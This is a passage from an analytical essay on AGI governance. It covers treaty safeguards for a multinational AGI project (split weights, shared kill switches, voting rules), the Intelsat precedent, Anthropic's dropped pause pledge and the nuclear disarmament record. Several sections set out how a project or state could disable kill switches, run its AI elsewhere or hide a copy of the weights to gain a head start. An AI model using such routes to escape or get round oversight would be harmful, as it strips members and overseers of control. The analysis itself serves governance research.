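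The timing is easier for a handover, because the host can keep any deposit until the handover is complete. But it is hard to set a deposit large enough to deter and small enough for a government to agree to, and what seems large now may mean little to a country that AI has made enormously rich. Patell and Guest tentatively suggest depositing something that AI would not make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. A state with superintelligence might also take the deposit by force, though it would have to do so before the host could destroy the deposit.

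### Machines that enforce the promise

A foreclosure guarantee goes further than a penalty by trying to make the promise impossible to break. Patell and Guest consider AI that lacks the abilities needed for trampling, or that refuses to use them no matter who asks. For a handover, the equivalent might be an AGI that stops working for the project after a certain date, or obeys only a body that its members have properly elected.

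Developers can't yet make models refuse requests reliably, and outsiders would struggle to verify that no secret model existed. The AGI might also have invented weapons that work without it. An AGI that respects the promise could also help build another that doesn't, which Patell and Guest call the succession problem. They consider having each model refuse to work on successors that lack the guarantee, but this would deliberately take away some of the ability developers need to correct a model's goals, and it could make a badly chosen rule permanent.

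If a state broke its promise, automatic degradation would lock or destroy important assets, for instance by cutting the power to its military data centres. Patell and Guest compare it to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. A participant could report a serious violation to the UN Security Council, and sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so no one had to assemble a majority to impose them. If a machine triggers the penalty, a false or forged alarm could disable a country's defences.

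Active shields are weapons with built-in limits on attacking, such as a missile that switches itself off if it enters a particular country's airspace. They could make other countries safer while those countries waited for a project to hand over, but they would not force it to do so. They would be reassuring only if they made up a large part of the arsenal and inspectors were sure that nobody was building ordinary weapons to replace them.

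Patell and Guest call these mechanisms speculative and far outside normal security policy. Their nearer-term suggestions include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that developers train models to follow, appointing officials with a record of restraint, and giving Congress more control over the use of force. They think no single measure would be enough, but several together might be.

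Legal limits can also go out of date. Patell and Guest cite a 2014 American bill that defined significant armed conflict as combat involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week. An AI-run attack might involve no soldiers and end within a day. A law requiring a handover of "the project's models" could similarly fail to cover what the project had built by then.

They are more optimistic about promises made under uncertainty. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, or expect to catch up eventually. The promise then only needs to make war look worse than waiting. Members of an AGI project might also accept an imperfect promise if they thought the United States would otherwise build AGI alone.

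### The locks in MacAskill's design

MacAskill's draft treaty for Forethought sets a deadline for definitive arrangements, five years after AGI or 2045 at the latest. This is better than a promise with no date, such as the nuclear powers' pledge to disarm. An expert committee could be slow to declare that the project had achieved AGI, but it could not move the 2045 deadline.

The clause doesn't specify what happens if the deadline passes without an agreement. If the interim rules continue, whoever benefits from them can keep them by refusing every proposal. The United States could also block any amendment that reduced its power, just as it could block a release of the weights.

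The proposal that accompanies the treaty text adds two technical safeguards meant to stop the United States from seizing the data centres after the project creates AGI. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres, half of which would be outside the United States. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the nine founders, so that six founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights.

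The table compares how these devices might work at two stages. Its entries are inferences, because nobody has tried any of them on an AGI project.

| Device | While members still have leverage | Once the project has superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for definitive arrangements | Gives members a date to organize around | Works only if the project chooses to respect it |
| Two-thirds majority | Stops the United States from making major decisions alone | Works only if the AI itself obeys the vote |
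| Split weights | Prevent one country from using a stored model alone | Fail if a new, undivided model replaces the old one |
| Shared kill switches | Make seizing the data centres costly | Fail if the project can disable them or run its AI elsewhere |

Splitting the weights might do more than MacAskill intends. If any six founders can decrypt the model, the eight other than the United States could do it without American consent. Half of the project's data centres would be on their territory, so they might be able to run it. Doing so would conflict with the voting rules, under which the United States can block a release, but it would give the others a way to respond if the United States refused to hand over. But any four founders could prevent decryption, even if everyone else wanted a handover. The protection is also weaker while the model is in use, because a data centre normally has to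 decrypt the weights to run it.

If each founder could use a kill switch alone, and each had a 1% chance a year of doing so for a bad reason, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown would be about 8.6% a year. Requiring several founders to agree would reduce that risk but would also give a country that had seized the data centres more time to find the switches and disconnect them.

The voting rule would be most durable if the AGI itself accepted major instructions only after a valid vote. MacAskill's draft gives members a vote on the constraints in the AI's constitution and suggests that these constraints should prevent loyalty to any single country or person. If this worked, more powerful AI would strengthen the rule instead of weakening it. But it would require solving the problems with foreclosure guarantees before the project started using AGI to build its successors.

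Forethought suggests that the project's lead depends on how fast and how long AI keeps improving, and on how little the project relies on outsiders. A coalition that includes the whole chip supply chain relies on outsiders less than a single country does. The membership that helps restrain the United States inside the project could therefore leave non-members with almost no way to make the project keep its promises to them.

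### Intelsat kept its promise

The best precedent for the interim clause is Intelsat, the satellite organization on which MacAskill bases his design. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States agreed to renegotiate an arrangement that favoured it and later gave up much of its control.

In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to set up a global satellite system with other countries. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements. Votes depended on each member's expected use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1%. New members would reduce that share, but a limit on their votes prevented it from falling below 50.5%.

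The United States could therefore block any decision, but for fourteen important kinds of decision it also needed votes worth another 12.5%, which meant winning over at least some Europeans. For some of these, such as budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% if members hadn't agreed after 60 days. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent by 1969. The interim agreements required a conference on permanent rules, which the United States convened that year. After two conferences failed to agree on the rules, a working group drafted a text based on a compromise proposed by Japan and Australia. A third conference approved the text in 1971, and it took effect in February 1973.

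The new agreements capped the American vote at 40%, however much Americans used the system. COMSAT lost its role as manager after a transition that lasted until 1979. The agreements also created a procedure for approving separate satellite systems, which the interim rules had not allowed.

Competition from domestic satellite systems in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s pushed Intelsat towards privatization. The end of the Cold War also gave the United States less reason to use satellites to win friends. Governments privatized Intelsat in 2001 but kept a small intergovernmental body, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, to supervise the new company's public obligations, such as keeping poorer countries connected.

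### Why the Intelsat promise worked

Forethought explains that everyone expected the American technological lead to shrink. The Europeans accepted unfavourable terms in 1964 because they expected to bargain from a stronger position later. The Americans cared most about early decisions, especially the choice of satellites that could serve developing countries, and were willing to give up influence later to get their way quickly.

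The United States had little to gain from breaking its promise, and less as time passed, while its potential losses stayed significant. It needed other countries to build or allow ground stations, and an international body with one vote per country allocated the radio frequencies. Refusing to renegotiate would also have undermined the diplomatic purpose of the scheme. Even so, American negotiators tried to make the interim period as long as possible.

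An AGI project's lead might instead grow after it succeeds. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence if it expects to become more dominant. AGI might also help its owner take over the other members' countries, which a communications satellite can't do.

Forethought points out that the United States depends more on its allies for AGI than it did for satellites, because it needs chips from Taiwan and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands. This gives allies leverage to secure a handover, but they could lose it once the United States had enough chips or could make its own. Allies would do best to use it early, to get locks and data centres rather than assurances.

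Intelsat's timetable is also discouraging. Its permanent agreements took effect about eight and a half years after the interim ones, and four years after formal negotiations began. If talks about an AGI project also took four years, and started only when it achieved AGI, they would use up all but one of the five years in MacAskill's clause. The balance of power might change drastically in that time.

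### Anthropic withdraws its pause pledge

A promise can weaken as the time to keep it gets closer, as Anthropic's did. In September 2023 the company published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. On 24 February 2026 it released a new version without that commitment.

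Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, it had found it much harder than expected to tell whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, for example, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but this didn't prove that the risk was high. Better models were available before longer studies finished. Second, governments had moved slowly, in a political climate it described as anti-regulatory. Third, some safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

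Williams and Freund emphasize competition in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic argued that if it slowed down and others didn't, less careful developers would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It also said that the old policy gave it an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting this could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

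The pledge was never as firm as many people thought. The original policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second version extended this to cases where a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They worry that dropping the pledge makes it more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, but they think honesty about this is better than leaving in place a promise it wouldn't follow. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports a harsher view among many outsiders who follow the company closely, who believe it broke its commitments.

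The analogy is only partial. Anthropic had competitors, whereas a successful project would have a monopoly and couldn't give the same excuse unless it claimed that a foreign government was secretly catching up. Also, no one else could enforce the pledge, so Anthropic could rewrite the policy whenever it liked. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by July.

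Thresholds would cause the same problem for a project. If handover depends on a finding that the project has achieved AGI, or that society's defences are ready, the evidence could be ambiguous for years. The project would then have a strong incentive to favour the interpretation that let it keep control.

Anthropic did not weaken the safeguards it was already using, and it promised to maintain its protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors did. But it gave up commitments about more capable models that it had not yet built. Similarly, a handover that had already begun might be easier to continue than one that had only been promised would be to start.

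### Making the promise before the project is strong

The founders could reverse the default in MacAskill's clause, much as the Iran deal did for sanctions. The project's legal authority would end on the deadline unless two thirds of the votes renewed it. The United States could then block a renewal but couldn't impose one alone. Members might still renew the authority repeatedly. If it lapsed with nothing to replace it, a race could restart, so they would also need to agree on a fallback, such as an inspection body that kept the limits on training.

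They could also negotiate the permanent arrangement before AGI, while nobody knows who would benefit most from it and the chipmaking countries can still refuse to cooperate. Members could receive working data centres and trained staff at the start, and a divided copy of each new model before the project is allowed to use it for further research. That would partly solve the succession problem, because each new model would be under the same safeguard as the last.

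None of this would stop a superintelligence whose controllers were determined to use it against the other members. But they would have to break the agreement earlier, when they were weaker and more people could stop them. The drawback is that more countries would have chips, expertise and pieces of the weights before anyone had tested society's defences, which would give thieves more targets.

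## What the nuclear powers' promise to disarm shows

Intelsat's members had little to lose by the time they kept their promise, but the nuclear powers promised to give up something they valued far more. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union committed by treaty in 1970 to negotiate nuclear disarmament, and China and France did the same in 1992. Russia inherited the Soviet obligation. All five countries still have nuclear weapons, and none has set a date for giving them up.

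### The Baruch Plan

The first offer to disarm came in June 1946 from the United States, the only country with atomic bombs. It probably had fewer than a dozen. Bernard Baruch, the American representative on a new UN commission, proposed that an international authority run the dangerous parts of atomic energy, much as Acheson and Lilienthal's advisers had recommended. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had, but only once the controls were working. According to OSTI, an office of the US Department of Energy, Baruch's one major change to the earlier plan was to call for "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto.

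Five days later Andrei Gromyko responded for the Soviet Union by proposing the same steps in the opposite order. According to an American government summary archived by the advocacy group ICAAD, the Soviet plan would have required every country to destroy its atomic stocks within three months of ratifying a treaty, and the Security Council veto would have applied to any system of control.

Either order would have left one side exposed. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors and give up its bomb project while the United States still had bombs and a large say in whether the controls were good enough. Gromyko's would have required the United States to destroy its bombs, its only advantage, before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing. The commission approved the essentials of the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none,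 but the Soviet Union abstained, and the plan was of little use without Soviet participation.

A different order might not have helped. The Soviet papers in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but didn't necessarily believe that agreement was possible or even desirable. The Americans didn't seem very ready to give up the bomb either, since they tested two at Bikini Atoll a few weeks after Baruch's speech.

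The early American nuclear monopoly is the closest historical case to a successful AGI project, because the United States alone had the capability and offered to hand it over. Its leaders had reason to think the monopoly would be short. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the wartime science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant had expected the American and British lead to last three or four years at most. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. So the holder of a monopoly may expect to lose it soon and still not give it up on terms that others will accept.

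### What Article VI requires

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. Members that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states, and all the others promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In exchange, the others get a right to peaceful nuclear technology and, in Article VI, a promise about disarmament.

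Article VI commits every member "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date", on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general and complete disarmament. It does not list steps or set a deadline.

The promise to disarm was deliberately vague. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical treaty drafts that mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. India and other non-aligned countries wanted the nuclear powers to accept concrete limits too, such as a halt to weapons production. Mexico proposed an article that named the subjects for negotiation, including a full test ban and the elimination of stockpiles. The superpowers accepted a duty to negotiate but left out Mexico's list. Sweden then got them to add the words "at an early date".

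The superpowers had reasons for promising only to hold talks, besides wanting to keep their weapons. Neither could guarantee the result of talks that also depended on the other, and arguing over each measure might have delayed the whole treaty for years. But the non-nuclear states accepted specific obligations that took effect immediately in exchange for a promise to talk.

### The deadline that members gave away

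The treaty did set one date, for a conference after 25 years to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for a fixed period. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely without a vote. In return, the nuclear states agreed to a set of principles on disarmament, which they added to at later conferences. The table shows some of the main commitments.

| Year | Commitment | What happened |
|---|---|---|
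| 1995 | Finish negotiating a full test ban by 1996 | Negotiators finished in 1996, but the treaty is still not in force |
| 1995 | Negotiate a ban on producing material for bombs | No treaty, and no sustained negotiations |
| 2000 | Preserve and strengthen the treaty limiting missile defences | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| 2000 | An "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate nuclear arsenals | No nuclear-weapon state has done so |
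| 2010 | Bring New START, a US-Russian limit on long-range weapons, into force | It took effect in 2011 and expired in 2026 |

The 2000 commitments belong to a list known as the thirteen steps. The 2010 conference replaced it with a plan of 64 actions, 22 of them on disarmament. Both lists are much more detailed than Article VI, but neither sets a deadline for complete disarmament. The nuclear states did best on the commitments that named a particular treaty and were already nearly complete.

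If the treaty had lapsed, the non-nuclear states' neighbours would also have been free to build bombs, so many of these states needed the extension as much as the nuclear states did. That made their threat to refuse it weaker than it seems, and it makes giving up their only chance to tie renewal to results look less like poor negotiating. Members of an AGI project whose legal authority needed periodic renewal could also need the renewal too much to make a strong threat to refuse it.

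### Two attempts in court

In 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was ever lawful. In 1996 a divided court held that it would generally be unlawful, but could not decide about an extreme case in which a state's survival was at stake. The judges were unanimous that states have an obligation to pursue and "bring to a conclusion" negotiations leading to complete nuclear disarmament.

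That is a stronger reading than many people had given Article VI, but the opinion was advisory, so nobody had to obey it. Christopher Ford, an American official who later ran the State Department's nonproliferation bureau, argued in a 2007 article, *Debating Disarmament*, that Article VI requires states only to make a sincere effort to negotiate. On his reading, a state can comply for decades without reaching an agreement.

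In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had exploded 67 nuclear devices between 1946 and 1958, sought a binding judgment against all nine nuclear-armed states. It accused them of failing to negotiate disarmament. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's general jurisdiction, and the other six did not agree to appear.

In 2016 the court dismissed the three remaining cases without deciding whether anyone had broken a promise. It held that there was no legal dispute when the cases began, because the three states could not have known that the Marshall Islands opposed their conduct. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it. A few months later Britain stopped accepting the court's jurisdiction over cases about nuclear disarmament unless the other four nuclear-weapon states also consent.

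The practical lesson for founders of an AGI project is that a duty to hand over is worth much more if the charter names a court that can rule on it and the project can't withdraw from that court's jurisdiction when someone sues. Someone would still have to enforce the judgment.

### The prohibition treaty

By the 2010s, many non-nuclear states had given up on persuading the nuclear powers to disarm and decided to write a treaty without them. In July 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in January 2021. It bans possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed state can join if it agrees to a timetable for destroying its arsenal, which the members later limited to ten years, with a possible extension.

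More than 70 states have joined the treaty, but no nuclear-armed state or NATO member is among them. The United States, Britain and France said in 2017 that they did not intend ever to join. The treaty's deadline therefore binds only countries that have no nuclear weapons to destroy. Its supporters hope it will gradually make nuclear weapons shameful, as earlier treaties did with chemical weapons and landmines. Such pressure works slowly, if at all, and it is too early to tell whether the treaty will have this effect.

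### New START expires

New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Russia had offered to observe the limits informally for another year and that the United States never formally replied. President Trump said he wanted a better treaty. Russia said it would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

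The treaty had been losing force for some time. It let each country carry out up to 18 on-site inspections a year in the other, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* explains that the two sides used these visits to check each other's data. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of Covid and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023 over American support for Ukraine (Associated Press, 2026). An inspection system can therefore collapse for reasons unrelated to what it inspects.

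The leaders of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen in November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) points out that the five nuclear-weapon states have held a formal dialogue since 2010 without tangible results. It adds that their 2022 statement was stronger, since it at least mentioned a world without nuclear weapons as their ultimate goal.

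### The 2026 Review Conference

NPT members review the treaty about every five years. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, as the previous two had. The immediate cause was a dispute over Iran, according to Flatoff and Kimball (2026) in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*. The United States insisted on a sentence stating that Iran could never have nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

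Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that single regional issues also deadlocked the conferences of 2015 and 2022. The lack of a document is poor evidence about disarmament, because members might have agreed on disarmament if they hadn't been deadlocked over Iran.

The negotiations over the disarmament section are better evidence. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear-weapon states, which agreed on little else, worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists passages that negotiators removed or weakened, including criticism of growing arsenals, a call for a successor to New START, and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not imply possessing the weapons indefinitely. Non-nuclear states had been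 making that last point since 1995.

*Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) reports that even the diluted draft would have reaffirmed the decisions of 1995, 2000 and 2010. Those earlier promises still stand, but the members could not agree to reaffirm them.

### How many warheads are left

The world had about 38,000 nuclear warheads when the NPT took effect, and the number rose for another 16 years. In *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) put the peak at about 70,300 in 1986. Their latest estimate, for the start of 2026, is 12,187, a fall of 83%. They stress that most of the reduction happened in the 1990s.

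| Country | Warheads available to the military | Total, including retired warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 620 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 |
| India | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 |
| World | 9,745 | 12,187 |

The total number of warheads is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling ones they retired earlier. About 2,400 of these remain, so if no country retired any more, the total could fall by at most another 20%. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia dismantles 50 to 200 a year. At that rate, it would take about five to twenty years to dismantle its remaining retired warheads, which number about 1,020.

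The number of usable warheads is already rising. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that it rose by about 130 in a year. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI)'s summary of its annual survey, *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), adds that China is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country and that France ordered an increase in March 2026.

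Whether the 83% reduction counts as keeping the promise depends on what the promise was for. There are far fewer weapons, but the number of nuclear powers has not fallen. The two largest holders gave up weapons they no longer needed once the Cold War ended, and each kept enough to destroy the other.

### The charge of permanent monopoly

India has complained most harshly. Jaswant Singh, then an adviser to the Indian prime minister, published *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998) a few months after India's nuclear tests. He objected that the 1995 extension had made the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states permanent. He argued that if nuclear deterrence kept the peace among the five recognized powers, there was no reason why it should be too dangerous for other countries.

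India had tried to gain equality by asking the nuclear powers to disarm. In 1988 its prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, proposed a plan to eliminate all nuclear weapons by 2010. A group of 28 mostly non-aligned states proposed another in 1996, with a deadline of 2020. The nuclear powers accepted neither plan.

India's tests weaken its moral case somewhat, because it joined the privileged group. It also had more ordinary reasons for wanting the bomb, including a 1962 war with China and a long conflict with Pakistan. But other countries could plausibly respond to a monopoly on AGI in the same way. A country that fails to get a share may stop arguing against the monopoly, build its own AGI, and then find good reasons to keep it.

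Supporters of the prohibition treaty make a more general objection. The nuclear states say they will disarm when the world is safer, but they have the most influence over how safe it is. A state can modernize its arsenal, frighten its rivals into doing the same, and then cite their arsenals as the reason it can't disarm. Kristensen and colleagues conclude that the nuclear-armed states appear to plan to keep large arsenals indefinitely.

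Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned reporters after the 2026 conference that the nuclear states are wrong to assume other countries will keep their promise not to build nuclear weapons if the nuclear states don't keep their own promise to disarm. So far most countries have kept it. The NPT has 191 members, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three had hostile neighbours. There is no clear case of a country building a bomb mainly because disarmament was too slow, though that could change.

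### What the nuclear states say in reply

The nuclear states point to their cuts, the largest ever made in nuclear weapons. They also say the treaty has achieved its main aim of limiting the spread of these weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, but there are nine today. The treaty's unequal rule may have prevented much proliferation that an equal rule would have allowed.

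The nuclear powers add that their arsenals also protect other countries. Japan, South Korea and most of NATO rely on American nuclear weapons for their defence. If the United States disarmed, some of these allies might build their own, so one country's disarmament could increase the number of nuclear powers.

Their main argument is that security has to come first. In their 2022 statement the five nuclear states said they wanted to create an environment "more conducive to progress on disarmament". Each can reasonably say that giving up its weapons while its rivals kept theirs would be dangerous. The trouble is that each state's condition depends on another state acting first, or at the same time:

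- The United States wants China included. One of its officials called a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate in 2026", as RFE/RL (2026) reports.
- China will not negotiate until the United States and Russia make large cuts, since each has several times as many warheads.
- Russia will observe the old limits only while the United States does, and it has long wanted British and French weapons to count as well.

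This can last forever even if no country is lying. It is the same disagreement Baruch and Gromyko had, with more participants. It can get worse, because a Chinese build-up meant to catch up gives the Americans another reason to keep their weapons. Trump described the problem at the Shenzhen summit, saying "Once you have the nuclear weapons, it's very hard not to have them," according to Kang in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*.

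### Schelling on racing to rearm

Disarmament might still be a mistake even if all these conditions were met. Thomas Schelling, who won a Nobel prize in economics for his work on conflict and cooperation, defended this view in *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?* (2009). He complained that people who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons rarely explained why the resulting world would be safer.

Schelling had argued since the 1960s that disarmament can't remove the knowledge of how to build a bomb. Countries that had disarmed would start building again in a serious war, or when they feared one. The first to finish could threaten the others or bomb their factories. Everyone would know this in advance, so "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis," he wrote, with a dozen or so countries keeping plans for rapid rearmament and lists of enemy sites to attack.

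Suppose two countries have disarmed and one starts to cheat. The other begins building weapons as soon as it notices. The cheat's head start is the time the other takes to notice, plus any difference in how long they take to build.

| Cheat needs | Rival needs | Rival notices after | Warning before the cheat's first bomb | Time the cheat is the only one armed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 180 days | 30 days | 150 days | 30 days |
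| 180 days | 180 days | 120 days | 60 days | 120 days |
| 60 days | 180 days | 30 days | 30 days | 150 days |
| 60 days | 60 days | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |

The first row leaves five months for diplomacy or sanctions. The third row shows what happens if one country has secretly prepared to build quickly. Its rival can protect itself by preparing too, which produces the last row. The cheat's head start returns to 30 days, but the warning is also 30 days. Schelling worried about this kind of situation, in which both countries are ready to rearm at short notice even though neither has broken the agreement yet.

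His critics draw the opposite conclusion from similar facts. The journalist Jonathan Schell argued in *The Abolition* (1984) that the ability to rebuild could itself deter cheating. A country that raced ahead would have the only bombs for a few weeks before its victim built its own. It would gain little from such a short head start, especially if the victim's factories were well protected. Better inspections would shorten the head start further.

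Schelling's comparison also understates the danger of the world we have. Existing arsenals could kill hundreds of millions of people in a day, whether by accident or on purpose, and countries have come close to using them. A rearmament race would begin with a few bombs instead of thousands. Keeping arsenals doesn't prevent such races either. Knox (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, estimates that without New START the United States and Russia could field hundreds more weapons within weeks and double their deployed forces within a few years.

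Schelling's argument therefore best supports taking care over how countries disarm. They would need fast inspections, similar abilities to rebuild, and slow procedures for rebuilding. The argument doesn't establish that a world with 12,000 warheads is safer than one with none, or even one with a few hundred.

### South Africa gave up its bombs

One country, South Africa, built nuclear weapons and then destroyed them all. It had made six bombs by 1989, with a seventh unfinished. F. W. de Klerk became president that September and soon ended the programme. Workers had dismantled the bombs before the country joined the NPT in July 1991, and de Klerk made this public in March 1993.

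Giving up nuclear weapons was easier for South Africa than it would be for the United States or Russia. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, which removed the main military threat, the Cold War was ending, and no neighbour had nuclear weapons. The government also wanted to end its isolation, and keeping the bombs would have made that harder. Many people suspect that the white government also didn't want to leave nuclear weapons to a government led by the African National Congress.

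If that suspicion is right, an AGI project might be more willing to disperse its powers shortly before a change of government than at any other time. Leaders have little reason to weaken their office until they expect to lose it, when they may want their successors to have less power. But a president about to lose an election could also use the AGI to stay in office.

South Africa made its disarmament hard to verify by dismantling its bombs in secret and destroying most of the technical records. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency had to reconstruct what had existed. They compared operating records with the amount of enriched uranium and found nothing to suggest that the government was hiding any. But South Africa kept the uranium, which is the hardest ingredient of a bomb to make. It had about 200 kilograms, enough for several bombs.

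South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons voluntarily, so a state that holds a decisive weapon won't always keep it, as the five nuclear powers have. But South Africa did so when it no longer needed the bombs and keeping them had become expensive. Ukraine had less choice. In the 1990s it sent the Soviet warheads it had inherited to Russia in return for assurances about its borders. Russia later broke those assurances, which other countries have surely noticed.

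### From warheads to AGI

The nuclear powers' best excuse for keeping their weapons is that the other powers still have theirs. A single worldwide AGI project would not have that kind of excuse for refusing to dissolve, though a project that left China out would.

However, having rivals also helped disarmament, because the United States and Russia could trade cuts, and each got a weaker opponent in return. A single project would have no rival to trade cuts with. In return for a handover, it would have to accept things like money, legitimacy or chipmaking equipment, which might not be worth much to an organization with superintelligence. Judging by the nuclear record, we may therefore overestimate how much rivalry would hinder a handover and underestimate how hard it would be to offer the project enough in return.

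Non-nuclear states mostly want nuclear weapons to disappear, whereas most countries would want to use AGI. Selling access to AGI is therefore closer to the NPT's promise to share peaceful nuclear technology than to its promise to disarm. The nuclear powers have kept the sharing promise better, though they still restrict enrichment and reprocessing equipment that could also supply a bomb programme. Their failure to disarm is weak evidence that a project would refuse to share AGI for medicine or business, but much better evidence that it would be slow to give up whatever made it stronger than everyone else.

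Schelling's argument applies most directly to closing the project and deleting the weights, and it may be even stronger there because somebody could hide a copy. Suppose the cheat in the earlier example has kept the weights and can restart its AGI in three days, while its honest rival notices after 30 days and then needs 180 days to train a new one. The cheat's AGI would run for 27 days before anyone else knew, and it would be the only AGI for 207 days (30 + 180 − 3).

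If the rival had legally kept its own copy and could also restart in three days, the head start would be only 30 days. Allowing several known copies under inspection might therefore protect better against cheating than an agreement to keep none, even though each extra copy could be stolen. This argument is weaker for nuclear weapons, because a hidden set of weights can run on as many chips as its owner has, while hiding a bomb gives its owner only one bomb.

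Inspection is the largest practical difference between nuclear disarmament and dissolving an AGI project. Inspectors could check South Africa's disarmament because uranium is a physical material, and the amount going into a plant limits the number of bombs that can come out. No similar limit applies to copies of a file, so inspectors could not tell whether an AGI project had shown them every copy. They could count chips and data centres, much as American and Russian inspectors counted missiles. From that they could work out how much AI someone could run, but not whether the project had deleted its files as promised.

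## When does the safety argument become a permanent excuse?

The nuclear powers say the world isn't safe enough yet for them to disarm. The leaders of an AGI project could give the same reason for keeping its monopoly at every review, and they might believe it each time.

### How the argument renews itself

Suppose the project's members review its monopoly every five years. Its leaders could argue for renewal like this:

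1. Our newest model is more capable than the last one, so releasing it would be more dangerous.
2. Only we have studied it closely, so our estimate of the danger is the best available.
3. There has been no catastrophe in the past five years, so the monopoly is working.
4. You should therefore renew it.

The leaders' safety argument could sound reasonable, and they could repeat it word for word in another five or fifty years. They would also lose power, and perhaps their jobs, if they estimated that the danger was low. If there had been a catastrophe, they could have cited it as proof of the danger.

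The claim about the newest model refers to a different model each time the project builds one. Suppose releasing the project's first AGI would carry an 8% risk of catastrophe, and better defences halve the risk from any given model every five years. If the project also builds a model twice as dangerous as the last every five years, the risk from releasing the newest one will still be 8% each time.

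| Year | Risk from releasing the first model | Risk from releasing the newest model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 8% |
| 5 | 4% | 8% |
| 10 | 2% | 8% |
| 15 | 1% | 8% |

If the members will accept a 2% risk, they can release the first model after ten years but can never release the newest. So a promise to release "the project's AI" when it is safe could lead to permanent delay, even if everyone is honest and defences are improving quickly. A promise to release a particular model when it is safe would not have this problem.

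The lack of a catastrophe is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose five years without one would be 95% likely whether the monopoly is preventing a catastrophe or isn't needed. Then those five years shouldn't change anyone's mind about whether the monopoly is needed.

To learn more about whether wide access is dangerous, the project has to try something whose result depends on the answer. Suppose it releases a weaker model, and the chance of a serious incident is 60% if wide access is dangerous and 5% if it isn't. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that wide access is dangerous should lower that to about 30% after seeing no incident (0.5 × 0.4, divided by 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.95). The project can't get this evidence if it never releases anything.

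### Insincere or unfalsifiable

People who suspect the project of making excuses could mean that its leaders are insincere and care more about power than safety. They could also mean that no possible evidence would count against the safety argument.

Even if the leaders gain from delay, they could be right. A surgeon earns more if you have an operation, but you may still need it. It makes sense to get a second opinion from someone who won't be paid for the operation, but it would be foolish to refuse treatment just because the surgeon profits from it.

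An unfalsifiable argument may have a true conclusion. But it would support delay just as strongly if release were perfectly safe, so it doesn't help the members decide whether release is safe.

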